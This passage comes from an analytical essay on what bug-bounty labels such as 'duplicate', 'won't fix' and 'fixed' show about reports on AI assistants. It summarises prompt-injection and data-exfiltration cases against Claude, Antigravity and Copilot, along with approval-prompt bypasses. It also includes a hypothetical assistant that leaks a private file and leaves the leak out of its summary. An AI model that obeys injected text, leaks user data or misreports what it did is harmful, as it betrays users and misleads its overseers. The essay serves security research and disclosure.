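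Varonis also explains that Google can't easily add the missing check, because looking up a user's authority in Google Cloud requires that user to have an identity there, and the tool exists largely so that users don't need one. But Amazon's equivalent limits the damage by splitting the work among several controllers with narrower powers, and Microsoft's does so by letting each part of a Kubernetes system use a separate identity, though neither removes the problem. O'Leary therefore seems to have a good case that the design could be safer, while Google has a reasonable case that a customer who follows its advice is not exposed to a takeover of the whole organisation.

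The two sides agree on almost everything that a triager could test. Google's spokesperson did not deny that the bypass works, and described the conditions under which it does. Google also takes the outcome seriously in general. In November 2026, it introduced a $250,000 reward for architectural flaws that give an attacker full administrative control (Arghire, 2026, *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*). The two sides disagree about whether Google or its customer is responsible for preventing the attack, and rerunning the demonstration could not settle that.

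A dispute of this kind could easily arise over the leaking assistant. Varonis calls the Config Connector problem a "confused deputy", meaning a program with broad authority that acts on the instructions of someone with less. Similarly, the assistant can read a private file and takes orders from whoever wrote a web page. A vendor could confirm every line of the researcher's logs and still answer that the user chose to give the assistant access to the file.

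#### Why the report stayed "accepted"

Antipov says Google did not explain why it left the report open. O'Leary draws two incompatible conclusions from the status, writing in one place that Google is fixing the problem without paying for it and in another that Google refuses to fix it. A more modest explanation is that the product team's bug was still open, which "accepted" covers. The April message had also left room for a change. One Slashdot commenter guessed that the engineers had kept the case open to add warnings or another safeguard to keep customers from making the mistake.

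O'Leary still has a fair complaint about the label. The panel had decided that the product was working as intended, which is one of the listed reasons for Google's "won't fix" status. Google instead left the report at "accepted", so its tracker conflicted with its public position. Anyone who cited only the tracker in June would have quoted the current status accurately but omitted two later statements in which Google rejected the finding.

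### Reproducing a behaviour that varies

A single reproduction is stronger evidence about Config Connector than about a language model, because a model's output varies between runs. Reproducing a model's behaviour once shows that someone other than the reporter can trigger it, but is weak evidence of how often it occurs. If an assistant leaks a file in 10 per cent of attempts, a triager who tries up to ten times has a 65 per cent chance of seeing a leak, and could then truthfully record that the report reproduces.

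Triagers can also miss common behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in 30 per cent of attempts, three attempts will all fail to reproduce it about a third of the time. On HackerOne, the report might then move to "needs more info", where it closes automatically as "informative" after more than 30 days.

OpenAI's 50 per cent threshold for hijacked agents is meant for this problem, but the rule doesn't specify how many attempts to make. Suppose, for illustration, that a triager makes ten attempts and passes the report if the behaviour appears in at least five. If the true rate is p, the chance of exactly k successes is C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the ten attempts succeed. For a true rate of 40 per cent, the chance of exactly five successes is 20.1 per cent, of six 11.1 per cent, of seven 4.2 per cent, and of eight or more about 1.2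 per cent. These add up to about 37 per cent, so this behaviour would pass more than a third of the time despite falling short of the threshold.

| True rate | Chance of passing with 10 attempts | Chance of passing with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |
| 70% | 95% | over 99.9% |

A behaviour with a true rate of 60 per cent deserves to pass a ten-attempt test, but would fail it about one time in six. If a reader starts out thinking that 40 and 60 per cent are equally likely, learning that the report passed should raise their confidence in the higher rate only from 50 to about 69 per cent. A hundred attempts would separate the two rates well, but a triager with a long queue is unlikely to make that many by hand.

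These figures assume that the attempts are independent and the rate stays the same. If the triager runs all ten attempts in one conversation, an early leak may make later ones more likely, and the attempts then provide less information than ten in separate conversations. If the vendor updates the model between the reporter's test and the triager's, the two tests measure different rates.

The triager's attempts are still better evidence than the same number made by the reporter, because reporters usually choose what to send. Suppose the researcher tries five wordings of her web page, ten times each, and every wording has a true leak rate of 40 per cent. The chance that at least one wording leaks five or more times is about 90 per cent, and she would naturally report that one. When a triager runs the chosen page ten more times, the chance of five or more leaks is only 37 per cent. To assess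 a claim about frequency, a reader therefore needs the triager's count of successes and attempts, which neither "triaged" nor "accepted" provides on any of the four systems.

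## What "duplicate" establishes

Vendors close a report as a "duplicate" when an outsider has already sent them a valid report of the same problem, but also when nobody outside the company had reported it, or when the earlier report was wrong. Reporters usually take the label to mean that the finding is real but someone else reported it first, which is correct only in the first case.

HackerOne lets a customer mark a report "duplicate" if somebody has already reported the issue, if the customer already knew about it in some other way, or if one fix resolves several reports. Salesforce's *Achieve Success with Your Vulnerability Report* also includes bugs that the company's own staff found first. Google uses "duplicate" only if the same reporter or another outsider has reported the issue before. If Google's staff found it first, Google marks the report "won't fix" instead. A Google duplicate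 is therefore better evidence that an outsider had already seen the problem, though that outsider may be the reporter herself.

An analyst can close a report as a duplicate without reproducing it, by reading it and matching it to another report. *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal*, by Pearson and Russchen, describes an AI agent at HackerOne that suggests matches by comparing vulnerability categories, attack text and metadata. They put the accuracy of its suggestions at 80 to 95 per cent. A person makes the final decision, but the median time per report fell from 94 seconds to 62, which is too short to test a language model properly.

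### What reputation points add

HackerOne keeps a reputation score for each reporter, and the points for a duplicate depend on what happened to the original report. HackerOne's *Reputation* and its list of report states give these values:

| The original report | Points for the duplicate |
|---|---|
| The vendor resolved it after the duplicate arrived | +2 |
| The vendor had resolved it before the duplicate arrived | 0 |
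| The vendor closed it as "informative" | 0 |
| Its author withdrew it as "not applicable" | 0 |
| The vendor resolved it, and it was public before the duplicate arrived | −5 |
| The vendor rejected it as "not applicable" | −5 |

Two reporters can thus truthfully say that a vendor closed their reports as duplicates, even though one found a defect that the vendor later fixed and the other repeated someone else's mistake. Reporters can look up the points in their own log. A gain of two is good evidence that the original report was valid, but a loss of five is ambiguous, since the reporter may have repeated either an invalid report or a valid one that was already public. The score can also change later. If the vendor first marks a report "triaged", the reporter gains seven points and keeps them until the vendor closes the original.

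### Anthropic's repair project

Anthropic gives "duplicate" another meaning for reports of ways to bypass Claude Code's approval prompt. Under its May 2026 policy, it will probably close such a report as a duplicate if the "more holistic fix" it is working on would cover the bypass, even if nobody has reported that bypass before.

Earlier reporters of similar problems received separate credit. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025) describes an approval-prompt bypass reported by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, and OSV's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026) describes another from a different reporter. Each bypass has its own CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Someone who found a third bypass under the May policy could have done equally good work and had the report marked only as a duplicate.

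Anthropic has a sensible reason for this, as a redesign may protect users better than a series of small patches. But the label then depends on a prediction that the redesign will fix the reported bypass. Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* advises vendors to treat anything that a broad fix misses as a new vulnerability and pay for it. A reporter whose finding Anthropic closed this way therefore has good reason to retest it after the redesign.

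### When are two reports the same?

Bugcrowd's test for a duplicate in ordinary software is whether fixing the first problem also fixes the second. Ten database flaws of one type usually need ten repairs, so they count as ten findings. Fifty pages that all lack the same protection may need only one change, in which case Bugcrowd treats every report after the first as a duplicate. Anderson's *Duplicate, related or known vulnerability reports* gives Intigriti's customers much the same test. Engineers can often check this by applying the first fix and rerunning the second report's demonstration.

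Judging duplicates by resemblance works less well, even for software. In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program huge numbers of inputs to make it crash, and researchers then have to work out how many bugs caused the crashes. In an experiment reported in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), one common method counted 57,142 crashing inputs as "unique", although nine patches fixed them all. A second method, which compared the program's state at each crash, counted far fewer but sometimes merged different bugs. In five cases it would have discarded the only evidence of a separate bug. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) improved the sorting with a language model, but measuring the improvement required crashes from 50 already identified bugs.

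Behaviour reports are harder to sort, because there may be no faulty line to repair. Suppose the vendor of the leaking assistant receives five reports:

- **Web leak:** the researcher's own report, in which the line from her file goes to the web page's server.
- **Reworded leak:** the same thing happens with differently worded text on the page.
- **Email leak:** text on a page makes the assistant email the line to a stranger.
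- **False news:** a page falsely states that a shop has gone bankrupt, and the assistant repeats this to the user as fact.
- **Search leak:** nobody attacks the assistant, but it puts a line from the file into a web search while answering an ordinary question.

The number of "new" findings depends on what has to match:

| What has to match | How the reports group | New findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | All separate | 5 |
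| Output | The four leaks; the false news | 2 |
| Technique | The four that use text on a page; the search leak | 2 |
| Cause | Web, reworded and email leaks (the model obeys the page); false news (it believes the page); search leak (it misjudges what is private) | 3 |
| Fix | Web, reworded and search leaks (block outside sites while a private file is open); email leak (ask before sending); false news (check claims against other sources) | 3 |

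Grouping the reports by cause and grouping them by fix both give three findings, but the groups are different. Grouping by cause also assumes that somebody has established why the model did each thing, which a vendor rarely needs to do. Rao's *What do finding statuses mean on bug bounties?* gives a stricter definition for the platform Cantina, under which a duplicate must have the same root cause and the same realistic attack path to the same impact. By that standard, only the web leak and the reworded leak would match, leaving four new findings.

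If each differently worded prompt counts as a separate finding, reporters have an almost endless supply. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) warns that after a vendor blocks one prompt, another will surface, often the same day. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem at a two-day event where 495 people tested OLMo, an open language model, and prepared 200 reports. Reports were most often rejected for giving a new example of a known failure instead of showing a systematic flaw. The organisers introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 awards for more general failures. By the end of the first day, they had stopped paying the $50 for jailbreaks because people could mass-produce them.

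Counting by technique has the opposite fault. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, complains that some programme managers treat any two reports containing the words "prompt injection" as duplicates. In his three examples, an email assistant leaks a user's data through an image, an outgoing email or a web request. An attacker could use hidden instructions in all three, but the vendor would need to change a different part of the product to fix each one. Thacker recommends putting the actual bug in the title, such as "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent". That seems like good advice, particularly if an analyst has about a minute to look for a match.

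Counting reports by fix is probably the best way to run a bounty, but the count then depends on which fix the vendor chooses. If the vendor trained the model to ignore instructions in web pages, the email leak would be grouped with the web leak, and the search leak would become separate. Removing web access altogether would close all five with one change. A change to a model may also make a behaviour rarer without ending it. Suppose retraining reduces the web leak from 60 per cent of attempts to 1 per cent, but the email leak only from 60 to 20. Anderson's question of whether the first fix would have fixed the other report then has no clear yes or no answer.

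Under HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards*, vendors usually pay the first three reports of a systemic issue in full. They may treat later ones as duplicates if the same fix would cover them, so a fourth report can be as valid as the third and still be labelled a duplicate. But if a vendor has marked a report "resolved" and somebody gets around the fix, HackerOne counts the bypass as new. Whether a reworded attack is a duplicate could therefore depend on when the vendor resolved the original report.

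A report may also contain more than one finding. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), a study in which AI models searched for vulnerabilities, split bundled reports into separate claims before looking for matches. A triager with a long queue may not do that. The invented researcher reported both a leak and its omission from the summary. If an earlier report described only the leak, a vendor could close hers as a duplicate without anyone considering the omission.

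### Four duplicates against one assistant

Suppose the researcher's web leak arrived first, and the vendor later closed the other four reports as duplicates, each for a different reason.

The vendor matched the reworded leak to the web leak, which it then fixed. The author may write, "Another researcher had already reported the same leak, and the vendor has since fixed it." Most people think of this case when they hear "duplicate".

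The vendor had no earlier report of the email leak, but it was already retraining the model to ignore instructions in web pages. The author may write: "The vendor expects a repair already under way to cover the email leak I reported." She can't say that anyone else had found the leak, and the "duplicate" label alone doesn't establish that the vendor reproduced it.

An analyst matched the false news report to an old report about prompt injection that the vendor had rejected as invalid. The false news report's author may write that the vendor treated his report as a repeat of one it had rejected. He may also explain why he thinks the match was wrong, but the "duplicate" status doesn't support his finding.

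The vendor's own testers had found the search leak a month earlier. The author may write: "The vendor told me that its staff already knew the assistant could put private text into web searches." This is quite strong evidence that the behaviour is real, but it comes from the vendor's explanation. Google would have marked a report with the same history "won't fix".

### Asking about the original

Reporters who want to cite a duplicate should ask the vendor for the original's date, status and description, and whether it came from an outsider. The date shows whether the original came first and whether the reporter could have read it. The status shows whether the vendor considered it valid. Reporters need the description to check that the two reports match, since reports with the same title may concern different behaviour.

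The vendor may decline to share all this. HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports* lets each programme decide whether the second reporter can see the original, although HackerOne recommends linking the two. Salesforce gives general details "if possible", and Anderson asks Intigriti's customers to explain the decision when they already knew about an issue internally. If a vendor won't release the original, the reporter can still ask a narrower question, such as whether it also involved private text being sent out by email.

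The vendor's answers will cover only its own records. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan showed that hidden instructions could make coding agents from all three companies leak secrets, and that each company paid him. This was one finding if counted by technique, but no vendor had to treat his report as a duplicate of one he had sent to another. A report that is a duplicate at one company may be new to every other company and to the public.

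If the original does match, the duplicate is partial evidence that two people discovered the behaviour independently. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. He thinks the invalid reports so far are "all invalid in their own ways". If that held generally, a match would be a reason to believe both reports. It may not hold for language models, because a model can invent similar "secret instructions" for several people, who then all report a leak that never happened.

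Two reports may also be less independent than they appear. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, wrote in May that Linux's maintainers had received about one duplicate a day over the previous week. When he asked a language model on his own machine to look for a class of bug, it found, without any hint, one that somebody had recently published. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* attributes the duplicates to people running the same AI tools on the same code. Two such reports are closer to one test run twice than to two discoveries, and the same applies if two people copied a jailbreak from one social media post. Even independent reporters who agree on what the assistant did may share a mistaken explanation for it.

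## What "won't fix" and other refusals establish

Vendors refuse some reports because the behaviour did not occur when their staff tried it, and others because it did occur and they have decided to leave it alone. On HackerOne, both kinds of report can end up with the same label, "informative". A reader who wants to learn something from a refusal therefore needs the vendor's reason. The vendor of the leaking assistant could have any of these seven:

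| Reason for refusing | What the vendor might write | Evidence about whether the leak occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Not reproduced | "We followed your steps and nothing left the file" | Some evidence against it, depending on the number of attempts |
| Intended | "The user let the assistant read the file and contact websites" | Supports it, if the vendor ran the steps |
| Accepted risk | "It leaks, but the harm is too small to justify a change" | Supports it |
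| Outside this programme | "Please send this to the model safety team" | None |
| Already being worked on | "Our staff found this last month" | Supports it, if the two problems match |
| Impossible to repair directly | "Language models sometimes obey text in web pages" | Supports the general weakness, but not this leak |
| Not read closely | "Thank you, but this does not qualify" | None |

People easily confuse "intended" with "accepted risk", because the product stays the same either way. A vendor that accepts a risk agrees that there is a problem, whereas calling the behaviour intended means denying that there is one. The vendor's staff can decide that a behaviour is intended by reading the report, without running any tests.

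Of the grounds for refusing a report, only a failure to reproduce is evidence that the behaviour doesn't occur, and with a language model a few failed attempts are weak evidence. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, three failures don't rule out a leak that happens in 60 per cent of attempts. Ten failures rule out rates above about 26 per cent, and thirty rule out rates above about 10 per cent. Bugcrowd defines "not reproducible" with suitable caution. Its customer guide says the behaviour is not reproducible "at this time", and its researcher guide adds that the judgement rests on "the information given".

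### What the labels mean

"Won't fix" ordinarily means that a vendor has decided against a repair, but Google uses it more loosely. Its security team applies the status to any issue that does not warrant "tracking it as a separate security bug", and lists three possible reasons. The product may be working as intended, the security impact may be so small that Google has accepted the risk, or Google's staff may have found the issue first and already be fixing it. The bug-hunting website shows the status as "Closed". Google also gives the reporter an explanation, which is much better evidence than the label.

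"Informative" means that a report contains valid information but requires no action. According to HackerOne, vendors often use it for out-of-scope reports, for issues already listed on their security pages, and "to imply accepted risk". Reports also get this label when the reporter never supplied missing details.

"Not applicable" is a harsher judgement than "informative". HackerOne defines it as a report with no valid, reproducible issue and no demonstrated security implications. The reporter loses five reputation points for a "not applicable" report, none for an "informative" one, and ten for "spam", which covers reports that describe no legitimate vulnerability or are incomprehensible or abusive. A reader can therefore tell from the points that a vendor thought a report worthless, but not whether an "informative" report described an accepted risk or went to the wrong programme.

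"Out of scope" means that a programme's rules don't cover the product or the kind of problem. Bugcrowd's guide for researchers classes such reports as "invalid", although its definition mentions only scope, so a report could be marked invalid without anyone having tested it. Bugcrowd tells customers to point to the specific line of their rules that excludes the report, which anyone can check. Microsoft tells people who report problems in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for businesses, that a report outside the Copilot bounty might still qualify for a standard award.

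Bugcrowd renamed its "won't fix" status "informational". It explained in its announcement that the old label covered reports that were technically true but did not apply in the context, described something another safeguard already handled, or concerned an accepted risk. In one example, someone reported that letting researchers put links in their public profiles on Bugcrowd's website was an insecure design, since spammers might use the links to raise their sites in search results. Bugcrowd marked the report "won't fix" because it already told search engines to disregard the links and hid the profiles of people without a valid report. This decision could be described as accepting a small risk or as finding nothing to fix.

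"Won't fix" can imply that something is broken and the customer has chosen not to repair it. In Bugcrowd's view, that implication doesn't matter for many vulnerabilities, but some customers care a great deal about it for legal or compliance reasons. Its replacement, "informational", is more tactful, but readers can't tell from it whether the customer admits to a defect. When Bugcrowd announced the change, it also said it would count these reports as accepted, though in its guide for researchers it only calls them "valid".

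### Data leaving Claude

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported a data leak in Claude, Anthropic's assistant, on 25 October 2025. His account, *Claude Pirate* on Embrace The Red, describes how instructions hidden in a document could make Claude collect a user's private data and send it to an attacker. A default setting limited the addresses Claude could contact but permitted Anthropic's own file service, where the attacker could also have an account.

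An hour later, Anthropic's programme on HackerOne closed the report as "explicitly out of scope", explaining that it was a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed and published his account. In an update on 30 October, he wrote that Anthropic had confirmed that data leaks of this kind were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. He attributed the closure to a "process hiccup" that Anthropic would work on. SecurityWeek also puts the reversal after publication. The timing suggests that publicity helped, but Anthropic might have corrected the mistake anyway.

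Rehberger and Anthropic agreed on what Claude did but disagreed about which part of it mattered. Claude obeyed text in a document, which sounds like a matter for the people who train the model, and a triager who read only that half of the report could in good faith have filed it under model safety. But the network setting then let the data go to someone else's account, and an engineer could change that setting without changing the model. Rehberger suggested that Anthropic do so by restricting Claude to the logged-in user's account.

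Anthropic also had reason to consider the risk known. Its documentation already warned that someone could trick Claude into sending information to malicious third parties, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. A vendor may consider such a warning a sufficient response to some reports. In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic offers a discretionary $100 for reports that lead it to describe a security risk in its documentation. But the warning was a weak defence here. Rehberger notes that users might assume the default network option was secure, and few people watch an assistant closely enough to catch one transfer.

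Even the person who found this behaviour had trouble repeating it. The attack worked on his first attempt, but Claude then refused for some time, until he changed the material he gave it. If he had sent Anthropic an early version, a triager might have honestly recorded that they could not reproduce the behaviour.

mbgsec's *Claude Pirate* (2025), a commentary dated the same day as Anthropic's reversal, said that Anthropic "won't fix it". Anthropic had initially rejected the report only as "out of scope" for one programme, which left open whether anyone would repair the problem.

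The reversal also left that open. SecurityBuzz's *Researchers Say Claude Flaws Could Be Chained to Silently Exfiltrate User Data* describes a later attack, found by the security company Oasis, that sent conversation data out through the same file service. By May 2026 Anthropic had conceded more than it had in October. Willison (2026) describes Anthropic's account of how it isolates its Claude products, which includes this route among the risks the company had missed.

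If the leaking assistant's vendor were Anthropic and someone sent the researcher to the model safety mailbox, she could cite this case as a precedent, since Anthropic had previously accepted reports of data leaks as security reports. Her argument would be stronger if she could also name a setting that should have stopped the transfer.

### A refusal by Google that lasted less than a day

Google released Antigravity, a tool in which AI agents write and run software, on 18 November 2025. The security company Mindgard reported a problem the next day. According to Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025), a malicious project could leave behind a command that ran every time the tool started, even after the user reinstalled Antigravity.

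Google marked the report as triaged on 20 November and closed it on 21 November as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". Its closing message gave a different reason, "we already know about this issue", and linked to a page of known issues. The same behaviour can hardly be both intended and a known defect. Google uses "won't fix" for both situations, so the reviewer may have picked the wrong variant. That same day, Mindgard replied that its finding was not on the page, and Google reopened the report.

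On 25 November Mindgard published its account. Late that day, Google asked which setting Mindgard had used for reviewing the agent's work, then filed a bug with the product team, which would decide whether a fix was needed. Google also wrote that the problem initially seemed "not severe enough to qualify for a reward", but that the panel would take a closer look. At different points within a week, a reader could have correctly described the same report as triaged, refused, reopened or passed to the product team. Mindgard's account, last updated on 8 December, does not record a fix or a decision by the panel.

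The dispute was at first a factual one, over whether Mindgard's finding was the same as one of Google's two known issues, data leaks and command execution. The second issue applied only if the user had allowed the agent to run some commands automatically, and Google's page asked people to file a report if they saw the problem with that setting off. Mindgard had seen its problem with the setting off, so by that page's terms the refusal looks like a mistake.

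Google had a better case in the dispute over responsibility. Antigravity asks users whether they trust a project before its agent will work on it, and the attack works only if they say yes. Mindgard itself wrote that the agent was obeying trusted rules "exactly as designed", which is close to the meaning of Google's label. But Mindgard argues that the tool is useless to anyone who says no, so the question offers no real choice. It also found that the agent changed a file outside the project while a setting that should have prevented this was in force. Mindgard seems right that trusting one project should not permanently affect every later session.

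Google's page of known issues is weak evidence by itself, because Google can change it. On 25 November, Mindgard noticed that Google had broadened the description of the data leak to include more routes without telling Mindgard. Mindgard maintains that its finding fits neither version. Anyone who follows the link from the refusal now may read different text from what the reviewer applied, so a reporter should save a copy the day the refusal arrives.

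Listing an issue on Google's known issues page doesn't mean that Google has accepted the risk. Willison (2025) says the listed issues were ineligible for rewards but that Google was "working to fix" them. Mindgard's statement that Google had left the vulnerability it reported "deliberately unmitigated" therefore goes further than the evidence, particularly since Google had reopened the report four days earlier.

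Google did fix another flaw in Antigravity soon afterwards. Pillar Security, another security company, reported on 6 January 2026 that an attacker could run code even in the tool's Secure Mode. Google patched the flaw on 28 February and awarded a bounty, according to CyberScoop. Pillar's report was harder to dismiss because nobody could easily say the user had chosen a risky setting.

### The Copilot reports that Microsoft declined

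Around the start of January 2026, the cybersecurity engineer John Russell said he had found four vulnerabilities in Microsoft's Copilot. TecnetOne's *Copilot and prompt injection* lists direct and indirect prompt injections that exposed the system prompt, a way around limits on file uploads, and commands that ran inside Copilot's isolated Linux environment. Microsoft closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", as quoted by HackingPassion. Neither account mentions Microsoft later reversing that decision.

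Microsoft's stated reasons were that the behaviour had not crossed a defined security boundary, that its effects stayed within the user's own session, and that nobody had gained unauthorised data or greater privileges. In TecnetOne's account, Microsoft did not dispute that the behaviour occurred, so rerunning the demonstrations would have done little to settle the dispute, as with ConfigConfusion.

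The refusals also agree with rules Microsoft had already published, which excluded exposure of the system prompt by November 2024. The security organisation OWASP similarly holds that exposure matters when the prompt contains sensitive data or serves as a security control. Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025) added the company's severity criteria for online services to those for AI, which gave reviewers a second standard for faults that have little to do with the model. Russell's upload and command reports probably fall under the second standard, and commands that stay inside an environment built to contain them are not obviously a breach.

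The upload report is Russell's best one because he got a file past a block that Microsoft had chosen to impose. The right classification depends on what the block was for, which Microsoft knows better than Russell does. If it exists to protect Microsoft or other users, a way around it is a failed control, but if it exists only to keep users from wasting their own time, Microsoft can reasonably ignore the bypass.

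Russell's main reply was that Claude refused the same inputs. This is a decent answer to the commentators who had defended Microsoft by saying that language models can't reliably distinguish instructions from data. If one product blocks the inputs, the other could presumably do better. But Microsoft had argued that there was no victim, not that a repair was impossible, and Claude's refusals don't affect that argument. They also don't establish that Claude would resist a reworded attempt, as Rehberger's experience shows. The comparison soon became harder to repeat because, according to HackingPassion, Microsoft made Claude models available by default inside Copilot for most business customers on 7 January.

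In the same month, Microsoft patched a different attack on Copilot. TechRepublic's *How 'Reprompt' Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that one link could let an attacker take over someone's Copilot session and steal sensitive data. Reprompt and Russell's injections both exploit an assistant that follows instructions too readily, but Reprompt had a victim other than the attacker. Microsoft seems to have applied its stated test consistently. One could still argue that the test is too narrow, because an assistant that ignores its own limits may cause harm in ways nobody has yet demonstrated.

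### Report queues in 2026

Reviewers in 2026 have had many more reports to refuse and less time for each. Google paused open-source reports in October, citing automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The pause covers projects such as the Go programming language, and Markovic reports that Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

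In June, Apple capped the number of new reports that one researcher can have open and introduced a 30-day cool-off period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Researchers can ask for a higher limit. In its bounty guidelines, Apple also warns that it may stop processing reports from anyone who repeatedly sends ineligible ones, including AI-generated reports that no person has validated. Each pause lasts 180 days, and more than two can lead to permanent removal. Apple makes an exception for reports with especially strong proof. It argues that time spent on unvalidated reports delays the repair of serious problems, which is hard to dispute.

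Anthropic's May 2026 policy allows staff to close false or theoretical reports written by AI as "not applicable", and it requires reporters to validate every vulnerability and supply a working demonstration. Staff can therefore close a report because the reporter didn't test the claim, whether or not the claim is true. If a user forwards a language model's correct but untested guess that an assistant leaks files, Anthropic can properly close the report even though the leak is real and remains unfixed.

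A project can fall behind on valid reports as well as invented ones, and a tired reviewer may not be able to tell them apart quickly. Daniel Stenberg of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate. Willison describes many of these AI-assisted reports as credible.

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary software, but the same problem would affect behaviour reports at least as badly, since they take longer to test properly. An example with invented figures shows how overload weakens a refusal as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a reported behaviour is as likely to be real as not. If reviewers read every report closely and refuse 5 per cent of the real ones and 95 per cent of the others, a refusal should lower the reader's confidence from 50 per cent to 5. If they read only half of the reports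 closely and refuse the rest on sight, they refuse 52.5 per cent of the real ones and 97.5 per cent of the others, and a refusal should lower the reader's confidence only to 35 per cent.

The speed of a refusal can hint at what kind it is. Anthropic's programme closed Rehberger's report in an hour. That is long enough to run a demonstration, but the message discussed only scope, so the reviewer more likely compared the report with a list of exclusions. Closing a plain jailbreak report that quickly would have been correct. A report refused after two weeks may also have had only two minutes of review, having spent the rest of the time in a queue.

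Silence is even harder to interpret. A researcher who gets no answer from Apple may be in a 180-day pause, or may have tried too often to reopen a closed case. Apple's *Terms and Conditions* warn that repeated attempts after a final reward decision will get no response. Apple may also never have received the report. According to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026), the security startup Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks, including one that could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. Bynario could not submit that bug because it had reached Apple's submission limit after sending eight reports in 2025 and five in 2026.

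Apple had already patched one of Bynario's eight earlier findings, so Bynario wasn't an obviously unreliable source. After the *Financial Times* asked about the case, Apple contacted Bynario and began reviewing its reports. This means that Apple's earlier silence wasn't a judgement on the blocked findings, though it doesn't establish that they are valid.

### Are most refusals correct?

Vendors would say that they are, and they are probably right. Google and Apple have strong reasons not to discourage useful reporters, and both have restricted programmes that they previously used to attract such reporters. Many refused reports concern things the rules plainly exclude, so refusal is almost automatic. Of the three AI cases here, the Copilot refusals look defensible under Microsoft's published rules, and the vendors reopened the other two within a week.

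Even a programme that is nearly always right would also make a few well-publicised mistakes. Google's 200 or so reports a week add up to about 10,400 a year. If it refused 90 per cent of them and 98 per cent of those refusals were correct (both percentages are invented), it would still wrongly refuse about 187 reports a year, roughly one every two days. A critic could therefore list many wrong refusals without showing that the programme's reviewers were careless.

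The public record can't show what percentage of reports are accepted or refused. Google publishes only fixed reports on its bug-hunting site, which makes its reviewers look generous. Refused reports are mostly made public by the researchers who wrote them, who choose the ones they feel sure about, and this makes the reviewers look obtuse. A refusal can itself lead to publication. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Rehberger holds back some of his findings until Google fixes them, declines to, or lets a disclosure deadline pass.

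Google's statement that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid is some evidence for the vendors' side, but it comes from the people who made the decisions. It also describes the submissions as a group, so it is little evidence about a particular report from someone who has run the steps fifty times, kept the logs and found valid problems before.

Outsiders can test an individual refusal reasonably well using public evidence. If the reason was "not reproduced", they can try the same steps, provided the model and its settings have not changed. If it was "out of scope", they can read the rules in force at the time. If it was "already known", the vendor can say when its staff found the problem, but outsiders usually have to take its word. "Intended" and "accepted risk" are judgements about what a product ought to allow, which a second laboratory can't check, but readers can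 compare them with the vendor's own promises, as Mindgard did with Antigravity's settings.

To estimate how often a programme wrongly refuses reports, somebody would need a random sample of its refusals, including those no reporter complained about. A vendor could remove the sensitive details, give a few hundred of these reports to outside reviewers, and publish how many decisions the reviewers would have reversed and why. The reviewers would have to count factual mistakes separately from disagreements over responsibility. Otherwise, vendors with strict rules would look less accurate than those with lax ones.

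## What "mitigated" and "fixed" establish

When a vendor marks a report "fixed", somebody has usually checked that the reported behaviour stopped. The label doesn't show what the vendor changed, how many attempts the check involved, or whether different wording would bring the behaviour back. Researchers have retested several repairs to AI products, and in two cases found a flaw in the first repair within a week.

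### "Resolved", "fixed" and "mitigated"

HackerOne tells its users to consider a report no longer reproducible while it is marked "resolved". Before that, the report may be marked "retesting", which means the vendor has made a change and is waiting for the researcher to confirm that it works. If the researcher can't confirm it, the report may go back to "triaged". HackerOne treats any later bypass or recurrence as a new report, so the first can stay "resolved" after somebody has shown that the repair was incomplete, and a reader who looks up only the first report would not find out.

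At Google, a security engineer has to verify the repair before a bug is marked "fixed". Even then, Google tells reporters only that "we believe it is" fixed.

Neither company lists "mitigated" as a status. The word usually refers to a change that makes a behaviour rarer or less harmful without necessarily removing its cause, but Microsoft has used it in a way that sounds more final. In June 2026 it published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, a notice about a flaw that let an attacker obtain information through its business assistant. Microsoft rated the flaw Critical, described it as "fully mitigated" and told customers they didn't need to do anything, but did not explain what it had changed. Outsiders can't find out by comparing the old and new versions, because Microsoft runs the service and replaced the old version for everyone.

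None of the three words establishes that the vendor found the cause. If the vendor of the leaking assistant only restricted which addresses the assistant can contact, any of the three words could be accurate, and the researcher would have no more evidence than before that the model is deceptive.

### What a vendor can change

The vendor of the leaking assistant has at least seven options:

| Change | What it leaves untouched | How a later release could undo it | What the researcher would see |
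|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | The assistant's access to the file and the web | The next model's training omits the relevant examples | Fewer leaks, though perhaps still some |
| Filter inputs or outputs | The model's tendency to obey web pages | Staff loosen the filter because it blocks harmless pages | Her old page stops working, but a reworded one may still work |
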